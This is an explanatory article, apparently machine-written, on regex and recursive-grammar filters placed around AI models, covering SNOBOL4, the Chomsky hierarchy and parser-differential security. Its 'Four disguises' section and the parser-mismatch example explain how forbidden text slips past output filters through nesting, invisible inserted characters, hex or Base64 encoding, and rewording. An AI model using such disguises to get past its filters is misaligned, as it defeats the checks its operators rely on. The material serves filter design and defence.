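# Recursive grammar patterns and regular expressions as filters for AI systems

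## Text filters for AI systems, and what regular and context-free patterns are

A text filter is a program that checks text before an AI model reads it (an input filter) or checks the model's text before anyone receives it (an output filter). Companies use these filters to keep card numbers and passwords from leaking, to reject certain requests, and to block answers that break a policy. The simplest filters compare the text with a list of patterns written by hand.

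Most of those patterns are regular expressions, or regexes, which are short formulas that describe a family of strings, such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits". A basic regex cannot match brackets or quotations nested to unlimited depth. A pattern that refers to itself can match them, and programmers have had such patterns since the 1960s, when they appeared in the string-processing language SNOBOL4.

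People who want to get something past a filter disguise it, sometimes by wrapping it in layers. Context-free patterns might catch disguised content that current filters miss. They can provably match things that regular patterns cannot, and most filters use only regular patterns. Whether this difference matters in practice is much less clear, because that depends on which disguises people use and on what the filter does when it finds something.

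### A regex filter at work

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for putting checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, around a language model. According to NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, the regex rail runs a list of Python regexes at three points: on what the user writes, on what the model answers, and on passages that the system has fetched from a document store for the model to use. (The check on fetched passages is an input filter too, since the model has yet to read them.) One of the sample patterns is this:

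`\b(password|secret|api[_-]?key)\b`

The vertical bars separate alternatives. The piece `[_-]?` stands for one underscore, one hyphen or nothing, so the third alternative covers "api_key", "api-key" and "apikey". The `\b` at each end marks the edge of a word, which is why "passwords" does not match. With the case-insensitive setting on, "API_KEY" also matches. Another sample, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`, matches the format of a US Social Security number. It has no `\b` at either end, so it also matches inside any longer run of digits and hyphens that contains that format.

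When a pattern matches a user's message or a model's answer, the rail returns a record of which patterns matched, the bot replies "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that," and processing stops. The check does not depend on what a sentence means, so a pattern that matches the word "password" blocks both "Here is my password" and "How do I choose a good password?"

Vendors still ship and teach this old technique. The regex rail is fairly new to the library, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list it among the additions in version 0.21.0. Red Hat includes NeMo Guardrails in its OpenShift AI platform, and the quickstart in its *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* sets up almost the same two patterns, with "token" added to the list of words. In the quickstart's test, the message "Here is my password for the system" returns the status "blocked". In September 2026 Rob Geada of Red Hat published a tutorial,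 *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, which starts with a one-line regex and ends by suggesting a few targeted regexes in front of a trained classifier.

### Blocking and removing

When a filter finds a match, it can block the whole text, or it can remove the matched part and pass on the rest. Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, sells guardrails that can do either. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes their two modes (PII is personally identifiable information). Block mode rejects all the content and returns a message that the customer has written. Mask mode replaces the matched part with a label such as `{EMAIL}` and lets everything else through. Customers can apply either mode to their own regex of up to 500 characters, and can choose different modes for prompts and responses. The filter does not check the arguments that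 a model writes when it calls an outside tool.

NeMo Guardrails blocks any input or output that contains a match. If a fetched passage contains a match, it drops the whole passage and still gives the model the others.

A filter that removes matching text can leave behind a new match, a weakness that blocking filters lack. Suppose a filter deletes the word "cat" wherever it occurs, in one pass. Given "cacatt", it deletes the third, fourth and fifth letters and leaves "cat". A blocking filter with the same pattern would have rejected "cacatt" because it contains "cat". The problem is common enough that MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for it, *CWE-182*, "Collapse of Data into Unsafe Value", with cases from real products. In one of them, a web filter removed a script tag nested inside another script tag.

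A simple fix is to repeat the deletion until nothing changes, which takes one pass per layer. Another is to put a label in the gap, as AWS does, so that the filter leaves "ca{ANIMAL}t" instead of "cat".

### Languages and finite automata

Computer scientists call any set of strings a "language". The usage goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) defined a language as a set of sentences, finite or infinite, each of finite length and all spelled from one finite alphabet. The two strings "cat" and "dog" make up a language, and so do the infinitely many texts that contain a Social Security number. A filter's pattern describes a language, and the filter has to decide whether a given text belongs to it.

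A finite automaton is a machine that reads text once, character by character, and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For the Social Security pattern, twelve states are enough, one for each number of characters matched so far, from zero to eleven. A first digit moves the machine from state 0 to state 1, and a letter sends it back to 0. After three digits in a row, a fourth digit leaves it in state 3, because the last three characters are still digits. Once the machine reaches state 11, it stays there, and the text counts as a match.

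A regular language is one that some finite automaton can decide. Regexes in the strict sense describe exactly these languages, a standard theorem that Chekuri (2023) states in *Proving Non-regularity*, for a course on algorithms. Python's regexes have some features that go beyond the strict sense, such as the back-reference, which matches only if a later piece of text repeats an earlier one. None of the patterns that NVIDIA and Red Hat print in the documents above uses a back-reference, so the strict sense applies to those filters.

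### Context-free grammars and the stack

A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which allows one symbol to turn into some string of symbols, whatever stands on either side of it. The symbol may turn up again on the right-hand side of its own rule, and this is where the recursion comes in. The usual notation is Backus-Naur form, or BNF. In BNF, properly nested round brackets take one line:

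`<nest> ::= "" | "(" <nest> ")" <nest>`

A nest is either nothing, or an opening bracket, a nest, a closing bracket and another nest. To get "(())", we start with `<nest>` and apply the second option, which gives `(<nest>)<nest>`. Applying the second option again to the nest inside the brackets gives `((<nest>)<nest>)<nest>`. Replacing every remaining nest with nothing leaves "(())". The same rule can produce text nested a thousand deep. A language is context-free if some grammar of this kind describes it.

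A finite automaton can recognize context-free patterns if it has a stack, which is a pile it can add to or take from only at the top. To check the text "([])", the machine puts the round bracket on the stack, then the square one. When "]" arrives, it checks that the top item is a square bracket and takes it off. It does the same for ")" and the round bracket. The stack is empty when the text ends, so the brackets nest properly. The text "([)]" fails at the third character, where a round closing bracket meets a square opening one. If there is only one kind of bracket, the machine only needs the stack to count how many are open. Either way, the stack can grow as high as the text requires, whereas the number of states in a finite automaton is fixed.

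### Why a fixed number of states is not enough

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a machine with *n* states, and no stack, can tell whether round brackets nest properly.

1. Feed it *n* + 1 different texts: one opening bracket, two opening brackets, and so on up to *n* + 1.
2. There are more texts than states, so two of the texts must leave the machine in the same state. Say that one has *i* brackets and the other has *j*, with *i* smaller than *j*.
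3. Now add *i* closing brackets to both. The text that began with *i* brackets is balanced. The text that began with *j* still has *j* − *i* brackets open.
4. The machine was in the same state both times, and has since read the same characters, so it gives the same answer both times. One of the answers is wrong.

So a machine with *n* states gets at least one text with at most *n* + 1 nested brackets wrong. This holds for every *n*, so no finite automaton handles every depth of nesting correctly. The University of Washington teaches this result with the same set of texts, strings made only of opening brackets. The University of Illinois' *Proving Nonregularity* gives the general rule that a machine needs a separate state for each beginning of a text that it has to tell apart from the others.

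With two kinds of bracket, round and square, a row of *m* opening brackets can take 2<sup>*m*</sup> forms. Each form needs its own sequence of closing brackets, so the machine needs at least 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, which is more than a million at twenty levels. Chomsky gave a bound of this form in 1956 and used it in the note *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* to argue that English is not a regular language. An "if ... then" sentence can contain an "either ... or" sentence, which can contain another "if ... then", and English grammar sets no limit on this nesting.

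All of this assumes that there is no limit on nesting depth. If nobody ever nests more than five brackets, a finite automaton can do the job, in the worst case by working through a list of all the arrangements. Chomsky granted that a limit on recursion would make a finite-state grammar of English possible, but he argued that the grammar would be so complex as to be of little use. He was thinking of linguists who want a revealing description of a whole human language. His argument may not hold for someone who only needs a filter to track four levels of brackets, and whether it does depends on how large the automaton would be.

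Regular and context-free languages are the two lowest classes in the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Each of the four classes contains all the languages in the class below it, and others. The Turing machine in the table is the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer.

| Class | Machine | A language that this class has and the one before lacks |
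|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | (lowest class; texts that contain a Social Security number are in it) |
| Context-free | Finite automaton with a stack | Properly nested brackets |
| Context-sensitive | Turing machine whose working space is proportional to the length of the text | Any text followed by an exact copy of itself |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine with unlimited space | Programs that eventually halt |

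Exact copying ranks above nesting, though it may seem simpler, because a stack returns items in reverse order. That order works for brackets, where the last one opened is the first to close, and for a text followed by its mirror image, but not for a text followed by an exact copy of itself.

### Four disguises

A crossword site might have an AI assistant that is allowed to help with clues but not to reveal today's answer, "umbrella". The site filters the assistant's output with the pattern `\bumbrella\b`, but the answer can still reach the player in at least four very different ways.

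A forbidden word can hide in nested structure when the rule depends on where the word appears. If the word is forbidden everywhere, brackets make no difference, and a regex finds "umbrella" inside fifty pairs of them as easily as inside none. But suppose the assistant may write notes to the editor in round brackets, and the site removes these notes before the player sees the text. The word is then harmless inside a note and forbidden outside one, so the filter should skip the notes and search the rest. If its regex treats everything from the first "(" to the last ")" as a note, it skips all of "(see 4 down) umbrella (see 9 across)" and misses the answer. If the regex ends the note at the first ")", it reports a false positive in "(see 4 down (old clue) umbrella) Try again", because the player would never have seen the word. A filter that pairs up the brackets gets both cases right.

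The word can also arrive in pieces, with other material in between. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the international standard for text characters, gives an example in a report on security. A gateway looks for the word "delete" and lets "deXlete" through, where X is a special code that does not count as a character. Another program later drops the X, and "delete" forms after the gateway's check. Maintenance of the report ended in 2014, according to the consortium's notice *Stabilized Technical Report*, but the example still works. The consortium advises putting a visible replacement character in the gap, for much the same reason that a label is safer than a deletion in "cacatt". If the inserted material comes from a short known list, an ordinary regex can allow for it, as `api[_-]?key` does for the hyphen and the underscore.

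Encoding changes every character. In hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two symbols, "umbrella" becomes `756d6272656c6c61`. In Base64, which programs use to send arbitrary data as plain letters and digits, it becomes `dW1icmVsbGE=`. A pattern for the word will not match either string until a decoder decodes it. Text can also be encoded more than once, so that the first decoding yields another encoded string.

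A reworded message can get past a filter without any character tricks. "The folding thing that people hold over their heads in the rain" gives the answer away but contains nothing to unwrap, rejoin or decode. In Geada's tutorial for Red Hat, disguised and reworded requests got past the regexes, even after Geada had expanded the list to 35 patterns. The longer list also blocked all four innocent questions that Geada had chosen to test for false matches. One came from someone trying to enter recovery mode on a laptop, which matched `enter .* mode`, and another from someone who wanted to turn off a webcam filter. Geada tried only thirteen prompts in all, and warns that this is too few to draw conclusions from.

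## What SNOBOL4 patterns and modern regexes can match

A small research group at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed SNOBOL4. The group wanted a computer to do algebra, such as factoring polynomials with several variables. It produced four versions of the language between 1963 and 1966, according to *SNOBOL4* (Mitchell, 2022), a set of slides for a University of Arizona programming course. Ralph Griswold worked on all four versions and led the last. The name stands for "StriNg Oriented SymBOlic Language", which the group made up afterwards to fit the name.

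### Building patterns from smaller ones

A SNOBOL4 pattern is a value, like a number or a string. A program can store it in a variable and use it to build a larger pattern. Two patterns written side by side match one after the other (concatenation), and a vertical bar between them offers a choice (alternation). Griswold and Hanson (1980), in *An Alternative to the Use of Patterns in String Processing*, give this example:

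`KEY = ("re" | "trans") ("form" | "port") ("er" | "s")`

It matches eight words, including "reformer" and "transports". The regex `(re|trans)(form|port)(er|s)` matches the same eight, so nothing here goes beyond a finite automaton.

One of the built-in patterns does go beyond it. BAL matches any non-empty piece of text in which the round brackets balance. Starting at the left of `A(B())CD`, it can match only "A", "A(B())", "A(B())C" or the whole text. Griswold (1982) recalls in *The Control of Searching and Backtracking in String Pattern Matching* that balanced text was one of only four kinds of pattern in the earliest versions of the language. But BAL handles only round brackets, so matching another kind of nesting requires a pattern that refers to itself.

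A self-reference needs some care in SNOBOL4, because the language builds a pattern as soon as it reaches the line that defines it. Take the line `P = 'a' | 'b' P`. When the program runs it, P does not yet hold the new pattern, so the P on the right supplies whatever value the variable had before. An asterisk postpones the lookup:

`P = 'a' | 'b' *P`

Now the program looks up P only during a match, when the variable holds the finished pattern. SNOBOL4 manuals call `*P` an unevaluated expression. This pattern matches "a", "ba", "bba" and so on.

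That language is still regular, since the regex `b*a` also describes it (in a regex, the asterisk after "b" means "any number of times"). A self-reference at the end of a pattern only expresses repetition. To match a language that no finite automaton can recognize, the pattern needs something on both sides of the self-reference, such as an opening bracket before it and a closing bracket after it.

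### Griswold's nested lists

Griswold (1975), in *String and List Processing in SNOBOL4*, shows how closely such patterns follow a grammar in BNF. His example is a language of bracketed lists, which he calls n-tuples. A list has one or more members with commas between them, and each member is either a letter from "a" to "d" or another n-tuple. The grammar comes first here and the patterns second. (The book has capital letters in ELEMENT, which are small here to agree with the grammar.)

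```
<element> ::= a | b | c | d
<member>  ::= <element> | <ntuple>
<list>    ::= <member> | <member>,<list>
<ntuple>  ::= (<list>)

ELEMENT = 'a' | 'b' | 'c' | 'd'
MEMBER  = ELEMENT | *NTUPLE
LIST    = MEMBER | MEMBER ',' *LIST
NTUPLE  = '(' LIST ')'
GOAL    = POS(0) NTUPLE RPOS(0)
```

The asterisks appear only where a pattern refers to itself or to a pattern defined on a later line. POS(0) succeeds only at the beginning of the text and RPOS(0) only at the end, so GOAL matches if the whole text is one n-tuple.

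The text `(a,(b,c))` has nine characters. During a match, SNOBOL4 keeps track of a position called the cursor, which lies between characters and runs from 0 to 9. LIST has a short form, one member, and a long form, which is a member, a comma and another list. The match goes like this:

1. The cursor is at 0, so POS(0) succeeds. The opening bracket of NTUPLE matches, and the cursor moves to 1.
2. LIST starts with its short form. ELEMENT matches "a", and the cursor moves to 2. NTUPLE now requires a closing bracket, but the next character is a comma, so this attempt fails.
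3. The program moves the cursor back to 1 and looks for an alternative. No other letter matches "a", and neither does an opening bracket. That leaves the long form of LIST, which matches "a" and the comma. The cursor is now at 3.
4. `*LIST` starts a new list at 3. The next character is an opening bracket, so ELEMENT fails, and `*NTUPLE` starts a new n-tuple inside the old one. Its bracket matches, and the cursor moves to 4.
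5. Inside the new n-tuple, the short form of LIST matches "b" and then fails at the comma. The long form matches "b" and the comma, and a further `*LIST` matches "c". The closing bracket at 7 completes the inner n-tuple, with the cursor at 8.
6. The outer n-tuple still lacks its own closing bracket. It matches at 8, the cursor moves to 9, and RPOS(0) succeeds.

Backtracking means returning to an earlier position to try an alternative, and it happens twice in this trace, at the two commas. While the program works on the inner n-tuple, it has to store on a stack the place where it will resume the outer one. Each further layer adds another record, and the program uses the newest record first.

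SNOBOL4 tries every alternative before it reports failure. Griswold explains that this was deliberate, because if the search could stop early, a programmer would find it hard to tell from a pattern which strings it matches. COMIT, an older string language, had no backtracking in its patterns because of worries about running time.

Without the two anchors, SNOBOL4 looks for a match anywhere, so NTUPLE would succeed on `(a,(b,c)`, which lacks its last bracket, because the string contains the valid n-tuple `(b,c)`. A filter that checks whether a whole message has the right form therefore needs the anchors, while one that searches for a forbidden phrase should leave them out.

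### Patterns as functions from positions to positions

Unlike a grammar, a pattern can't be treated simply as a set of strings, because it also determines where the strings match and in what order they are tried. James Gimpel, also at Bell Labs, published a theory of patterns in 1973 that explains this, and set it out at length in his 1976 book, *Algorithms in SNOBOL4*. Gimpel (1986), a reprint of the book, points out that POS(0) and POS(1) both match the empty string, but in different places. The patterns `'AB' | 'A'` and `'A' | 'AB'` match the same two strings but try them in a different order.

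In Gimpel's theory, a pattern is a function that takes a cursor position in a given text and returns a list of the positions where a match could end, in order of preference. An empty list means failure. For the text "ABCDEF" and position 2, the pattern `'CDE' | 'C'` returns [5, 3].

Gimpel writes *cP* for the result of applying pattern *P* at position *c*. Alternation joins two lists:

*c*(*P* | *Q*) = *cP* followed by *cQ*

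For concatenation, SNOBOL4 applies *Q* to each position in the list *cP*, and joins the results in the same order:

*c*(*P* *Q*) = (*cP*)*Q*

If `LEN(1)`, which matches any single character, follows `'CDE' | 'C'`, the list [5, 3] becomes [6, 4]. Backtracking then only requires moving to the next item in the list.

The order of the alternatives can change what a filter deletes, but not whether it blocks a text, because blocking depends only on whether there is a match. Given "cats", a filter that deletes whatever `'cat' | 'cats'` matches would leave an "s", while one that uses `'cats' | 'cat'` would leave nothing. Perl and Python regexes also try alternatives from left to right, so they have the same problem.

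A recursive pattern becomes an equation in this theory, and the question is whether the equation has exactly one solution. Every pattern satisfies P = P, so the SNOBOL4 line `P = *P` is legal but defines nothing, and trying to match it typically sends the program into a loop. Gimpel proves a useful condition for equations of the form

*P* = *A B P C* | *D*

If *B* always matches at least one character, the equation has at most one solution. An opening bracket before the self-reference meets this condition.

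### Left recursion and the quickscan mode

A grammar can describe Griswold's lists equally well with the self-reference at the front:

`<list> ::= <list>,<member> | <member>`

The corresponding pattern is `LIST = *LIST ',' *MEMBER | *MEMBER`. To match LIST at position 0, the program first tries to match LIST at position 0, so it repeats the same step and the cursor never moves. This is left recursion, which is a problem for a procedure that works from left to right, though it is harmless in a description.

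SNOBOL4 has a safeguard against it. In its normal mode, quickscan, it assumes that every unevaluated expression will match at least one character, and it gives up on an alternative when too few characters remain. Gimpel uses this pattern as an example:

`P = *P 'A' | 'B'`

Suppose the text is "BAA". The program first sets aside one character for the final 'A', which leaves two for `*P`. Inside that `*P` it sets aside another, which leaves one. The next level would need at least two characters, one for `*P` and one for 'A', so the program tries the other alternative and matches "B". Then the two postponed 'A's match in turn. Gimpel proves that this gives the right answer for patterns of the form *P* = *P A* | *B*, provided that *A* always matches at least one character and that *A* and *B* are ordinary patterns with finite lists of results.

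The assumption can also be false, and then SNOBOL4 misses matches that exist. The one-line grammar for nested brackets in the previous section is a good example, because it allows a nest to be empty. A direct translation would be

`NEST = '' | '(' *NEST ')' *NEST`

Under the one-character assumption, the second alternative needs at least four characters, so an anchored match of "()" fails. Longer texts also fail, because the last closing bracket always has an empty nest after it, and quickscan requires a character there. The translated pattern therefore rejects every balanced text except the empty one.

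There are two remedies. The programmer can switch to fullscan, a mode without these shortcuts, in which this particular pattern works because a bracket comes before each self-reference. Or the programmer can spell out the empty cases, so that no unevaluated expression ever has to match nothing:

`NEST = '()' | '(' *NEST ')' | '()' *NEST | '(' *NEST ')' *NEST`

It is hard to say how often the problem arose in practice. Griswold reports a study in which ten programs gave the same results in both modes. Among 400 programs from many fields, only three used the setting that controls the mode, all to turn the shortcuts off. Griswold takes this as a strong sign that the side effects did not bother most programmers. It could also mean that some never noticed a missing match. In a security filter, a missed match would be a serious fault because the filter would pass the text without warning.

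The shortcuts also vary between versions of the language. Macro SPITBOL, a version in wide use by 1982, had none, so it did not protect left-recursive patterns. This affects even the example Griswold and Hanson use to show how directly a grammar turns into patterns. Their pattern for arithmetic expressions, `EXP = TERM | *EXP ADDOP TERM`, where ADDOP is a plus or minus sign, is left-recursive, and so is their pattern for TERM.

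### Every context-free language has a SNOBOL4 pattern

Left recursion does not restrict which languages SNOBOL4 patterns can describe, because it is always possible to rewrite the grammar without it. For Griswold's lists, the new rules are:

```
<list> ::= <member> | <member><rest>
<rest> ::= ,<member> | ,<member><rest>
```

A list is now a member, optionally followed by a rest, which is one or more further members, each preceded by a comma. The grammar still matches the same strings. The same change works for any rule that begins with its own symbol. If *A* can be either *A x* or *y*, then *A* is always *y* followed by zero or more *x*'s, and a new symbol can describe the *x*'s.

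Some left recursion is indirect, as when the rule for *A* begins with *B* and the rule for *B* begins with *A*. Substituting one rule into the other makes the recursion direct. Sheila Greibach proved in 1965 that every context-free grammar has an equivalent, apart from the empty string, in which each alternative begins with a character and any symbols for other rules come after it.

Such a grammar translates safely into SNOBOL4. Each pattern matches a character before it refers to any other pattern, so a text of *n* characters can lead to at most *n* nested references, and the search must end. Since SNOBOL4 tries every alternative, it finds a match if there is one. No rule in the grammar can produce the empty string, so quickscan's one-character assumption is true and excludes no matches. If the language contains the empty string, the extra alternative `POS(0) RPOS(0)` matches it.

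This argument leaves out the limits of real computers. The stack takes up memory, and a text with enough layers will use all of it. The search can also take a very long time, as it can with backtracking regexes.

### Beyond context-free grammars

A SNOBOL4 pattern can save part of the text during a match and use it later in the same match. Griswold's book has an example from text editors. A user types `/PROGRAMMING/CODING/` to replace the word "programming" with "coding", or chooses another character instead of the slash if the words themselves contain one. This pattern reads the command:

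`LEN(1) $ D BREAK(*D) . SEARCH LEN(1) BREAK(*D) . REPLACE`

`LEN(1) $ D` matches the opening character and immediately stores it in the variable D. `BREAK(*D)` then matches everything up to the next occurrence of that character. The `.` operator also stores matched text, but only if the whole match succeeds.

BNF can describe this, although Griswold presents it as something BNF cannot describe. There are only finitely many characters, so a grammar could have one rule for a command with slashes, another for a command with dollar signs, and so on, though it would be long and ugly. Even a finite automaton could recognize these commands.

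The picture changes when the saved text can have any length. This pattern matches any non-empty text followed by an exact copy of itself:

`POS(0) ARB $ X *X RPOS(0)`

ARB matches any string, starting with the empty one and adding a character each time the program backtracks to it. Given "abab", the program first saves the empty string, which fails because the text does not end there. Then it saves "a", which fails because the next character is "b". Then it saves "ab", and `*X` matches the second "ab". This language lies above the context-free languages in the Chomsky hierarchy. An exercise in Griswold's book uses another such language, whose strings are a run of A's followed by equally long runs of B's and C's.

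Patterns can also call functions. Griswold and Hanson check whether the first comma in a string comes after at least K characters:

`BREAK(",") @N *GE(N,K)`

Here `@N` stores the cursor position in N, and GE is the built-in "greater than or equal to" function. If the comparison fails, the match fails. The programmer can replace GE with any function, including one that runs a decoder or looks something up in a table.

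Mitchell's slides put regular expressions in the lowest class of the Chomsky hierarchy and SNOBOL4 patterns in the highest. Patterns that call functions clearly belong in the highest class, because the function can be any program. But their power then comes from the programming language and has little to do with patterns. A Python program that passes a regex's result to a Python function can also do anything a computer can do. A fairer comparison of filters would consider only what each notation can do by itself.

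Mitchell also asks why the industry chose regexes when SNOBOL4 patterns are "both simpler and more powerful". His summary of the SNOBOL4 notation takes 54 words, against 2,091 for Microsoft's quick reference on regexes. But Griswold, who created SNOBOL4, criticized it in his 1980 paper with Hanson. They complained that its vocabulary was too large and its matching procedure so obscure that the language's own designers sometimes had to read its source code to find out what it would do. They proposed a different approach to string processing in a new language, Icon, which had no patterns of this kind.

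### Recognition and parsing

Griswold's book warns that "Recognition is not parsing," which applies directly to filters. Recognizing a text means deciding whether it belongs to a language, while parsing it means working out its structure, for example which bracket belongs to which list. The program has to go through the whole structure of `(a,(b,c))` to match it against GOAL, but it reports only success. The programmer can attach a variable to MEMBER, but each new match overwrites the old value. Griswold writes that only the outermost level of a recursive structure is easy to get at, and that people often overestimate patterns because recognizers are so easy to write.

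A filter that blocks any text containing a certain nested form needs only a recognizer. To remove the form, the filter also needs its start and end positions, which a match provides. Filtering is harder when the rule depends on the layers of nesting, such as a rule that allows a word in the third layer but not in the second. The programmer then has to write the rule into the pattern or use a parser.

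Griswold thought that patterns copied from grammars were of little use for writing compilers. Gimpel was more optimistic. His book uses SNOBOL4 patterns directly in a compiler for a small language, something he says people had thought impossible. The two views are compatible, because a pattern translated directly from a grammar only shows whether a string matches, while one that also saves values and calls functions can record the string's structure as it goes.

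### Modern regexes

People often describe SNOBOL4 patterns as recursive and regexes as flat. That was a fair contrast for the early regex tools, but it is out of date. Perl, the language that did much to make regexes popular, has allowed recursion in them since version 5.10, released in December 2007. PCRE, a separate library that follows Perl's notation and serves PHP among other languages, had it earlier. A piece of text in round brackets, with any amount of nesting inside, looks like this in SNOBOL4 and in PCRE:

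```
NOTE = '(' ARBNO(NOTANY('()') | *NOTE) ')'

\((?:[^()]|(?R))*\)
```

The two patterns correspond piece by piece. `NOTANY('()')` and `[^()]` each match one character that is not a bracket. ARBNO and the last asterisk in the regex both allow any number of repetitions. `*NOTE` and `(?R)` both apply the whole pattern again. The backslashes make PCRE treat the outer brackets as ordinary characters, and `(?:` opens a group.

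Left recursion is also a problem in Perl and PCRE, which stop with an error if a pattern keeps calling itself without matching any characters. Quickscan tries to continue matching instead.

Regexes can also reuse captured text. The back-reference `\1` matches whatever the first bracketed group matched, so `^(.+)\1$` matches a line made up of some text followed by an exact copy. Back-references do the same job as `ARB $ X *X` in SNOBOL4, and Perl, PCRE and Python all support them. Perl also allows program code inside a regex, which is a counterpart to SNOBOL4's function calls.

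Python's standard `re` module has back-references, so it can test for exact copies, but it lacks the recursion that would let a pattern call itself to follow nested brackets. Regex engines have grown feature by feature and do not line up with the classes of the Chomsky hierarchy, which would suggest that a tool able to do the harder task of matching copies could also match nested brackets. Python's add-on `regex` module does support recursion.

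RE2, a regex engine from Google, leaves out both recursion and back-references, so its patterns are regular expressions in the strict sense. This lets it guarantee that search time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

AI filters use several of these engines. The regex rail in NeMo Guardrails runs on Python's standard module. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data in text, uses the add-on module. Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers, can apply customers' own patterns through Google's Sensitive Data Protection service. Those patterns follow RE2's rules.

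| Engine | Can a pattern call itself? | Can it require a copy of earlier text? | AI filter that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOBOL4 | Yes | Yes | |
| Perl (since 5.10) | Yes | Yes | |
| PCRE | Yes | Yes | |
| Python, `regex` module | Yes | Yes | Presidio |
| Python, standard `re` module | No | Yes | NeMo Guardrails |
| RE2 | No | No | Model Armor, for customers' own patterns |

Developers can therefore try recursive patterns in a filter without using SNOBOL4. Putting `(?R)` in the pattern list of NeMo Guardrails produces an error, because Python's standard `re` module does not support it. But a developer can write a separate check in Python with the `regex` module, which accepts nearly all the same patterns as well as recursive ones.

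## The case for grammars: a filter must read its input as the receiver does

The main argument for using recursive patterns in a filter comes from computer security. A filter usually checks text before it reaches another program, such as a database, a browser or a language model, and the damage depends on how that program reads the text. If the program can parse nested brackets and the filter can't, they will read some texts differently, and the filter's decisions about those texts will be unreliable.

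This argument belongs to language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began developing in 2009. LangSec treats the set of inputs a program accepts as a language in Chomsky's sense, and the code that checks the input as a machine for recognizing that language. On this view, a check is reliable only if it recognizes exactly the language the receiver accepts.

### Two principles

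Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, draw two principles from this. The first is that an input language should be no more complex than its job requires, and its parser no more powerful than the language requires. A format should allow nesting only if its messages need it, and in that case the parser should have a stack but no further computing power. Any spare power in the parser is available to whoever sends the input, so they want designers to treat it as a privilege, like access to files, and grant as little of it as possible.

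The second principle is that when programs exchange messages, security depends on both of them interpreting the messages in the same way. This conflicts with Postel's law, the old internet engineering maxim "be liberal in what you accept from others". Programs that follow it accept malformed messages and repair them in different ways, so they end up interpreting the same message differently.

The second principle supports recursive patterns wherever the receiver's language has nesting. Sassaman and colleagues complain that most hand-written checks use regexes at best, which cannot validate nested data. But LangSec's advice is mainly for people who design formats, and it is to make the input simpler. That is different from making the filter stronger, and sometimes conflicts with it.

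*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) discusses monitors that people place in front of a program they know to be weak. Such a monitor has to imitate how the program reads its input, and every refinement makes it harder to show that the imitation is exact. Sassaman and colleagues write that in this setting "more powerful" maps to "less reliable". They would rather fix the program or its input format. Someone who puts a filter in front of a language model is in much the same position, but usually can't redesign the model.

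### When the filter and the receiver disagree

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, identifies two common patterns in bugs of this kind. Sometimes the checking code is too weak to verify what the program assumes about its input. Other times, two components interpret the same input differently (a reading mismatch, or parser differential).

The crossword site from the first section shows how a more powerful filter can make things worse. Suppose the program that removes the assistant's bracketed notes ends each note at the first closing bracket. Given "(see 4 down (old clue) umbrella) Try again", it deletes everything through "clue)" and shows the player "umbrella) Try again", which reveals the answer. The recursive filter that seemed right in the first section pairs up the brackets, so it skips the whole outer note and passes the text. A simpler filter that also ended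 each note at the first closing bracket would have caught the answer.

Mismatches of this kind have done real damage. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file that a trusted authority signs after checking the applicant's name. Some programs store a string with its length in front, and others mark its end with a zero byte. Sassaman and colleagues describe certificates with a zero byte in the middle of the name. The authority read the full name, which belonged to the applicant, but some browsers stopped at the zero byte and read only the first part, which was the name of somebody else's site. Those browsers then accepted the applicant's certificate as proof of the other site's identity.

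Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) review ten flaws and exploits from the summer of 2020 in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*. One flaw was in a communications module for connected devices, which blocked access to certain file paths. Its check assumed that a path had a single slash at a certain point. A path with two slashes passed the check, and the module then ignored the second slash and opened the forbidden file. They propose rejecting every malformed path first, then checking whether the remaining paths are forbidden.

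A regex can tell one slash from two, so fixing this flaw did not require a recursive pattern. Neither did fixing the certificate flaw. In both cases, two programs read the same input differently, which can happen whatever their matching power. Extra matching power helps a filter when the receiver already has that power.

### Can anyone prove that two parsers agree?

Proving that two finite automata accept the same language is routine. As both machines read the same text, they are in some pair of states at each step. If one machine has 12 states and the other has 20, there are only 240 possible pairs. A program can search all the pairs that the machines can reach for one in which only one machine accepts. If there is no such pair, the two languages are equal.

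A stack can hold infinitely many different contents, so this method fails for context-free languages. It then matters whether the machine ever has to guess. A deterministic machine has at most one possible move at each step, and such machines recognize the deterministic context-free languages, which include the language of properly nested brackets. The language of texts followed by their mirror image is context-free but not deterministic, because a machine reading from left to right has to guess where the middle is.

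For deterministic context-free languages, a test for equality exists, though it was a hard problem that Géraud Sénizergues solved only in 1997. For context-free languages in general, no such test is possible, because it would also solve the halting problem: it would tell us, for any program, whether the program ever stops. The argument goes like this:

1. Take any program and write its run as one long text, a snapshot of its memory after each step, until it stops. Write every second snapshot backwards, so that a stack can compare each snapshot with the next.
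2. Consider all the texts that are *not* a correct record of a completed run. A stack machine that may guess can recognize them. It guesses where a mistake is and uses the stack to confirm that the two snapshots there do not fit together. So some context-free grammar describes these faulty texts.
3. If the program never stops, no correct record exists, and the grammar describes every possible text. If the program does stop, one text is missing.
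4. A test for equality could compare this grammar with a grammar for all texts, and the answer would show whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to avoid general context-free formats when security depends on two parsers agreeing. The databases PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite all use deterministic grammars, so this advice is not hard to follow.

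A filter can be stricter than the receiver, as long as the receiver safely handles every text the filter passes. The filter's language therefore has to be a subset of the receiver's, not equal to it. Sassaman and colleagues note that no general test exists for this relation, even between two deterministic context-free languages. A test does exist if one of the two is regular. So a developer can prove that a plain regex permits only texts that fit a deterministic grammar, but there may be no way to prove this for a recursive pattern. Arguments for matching the receiver's power tend to leave out this advantage of regexes.

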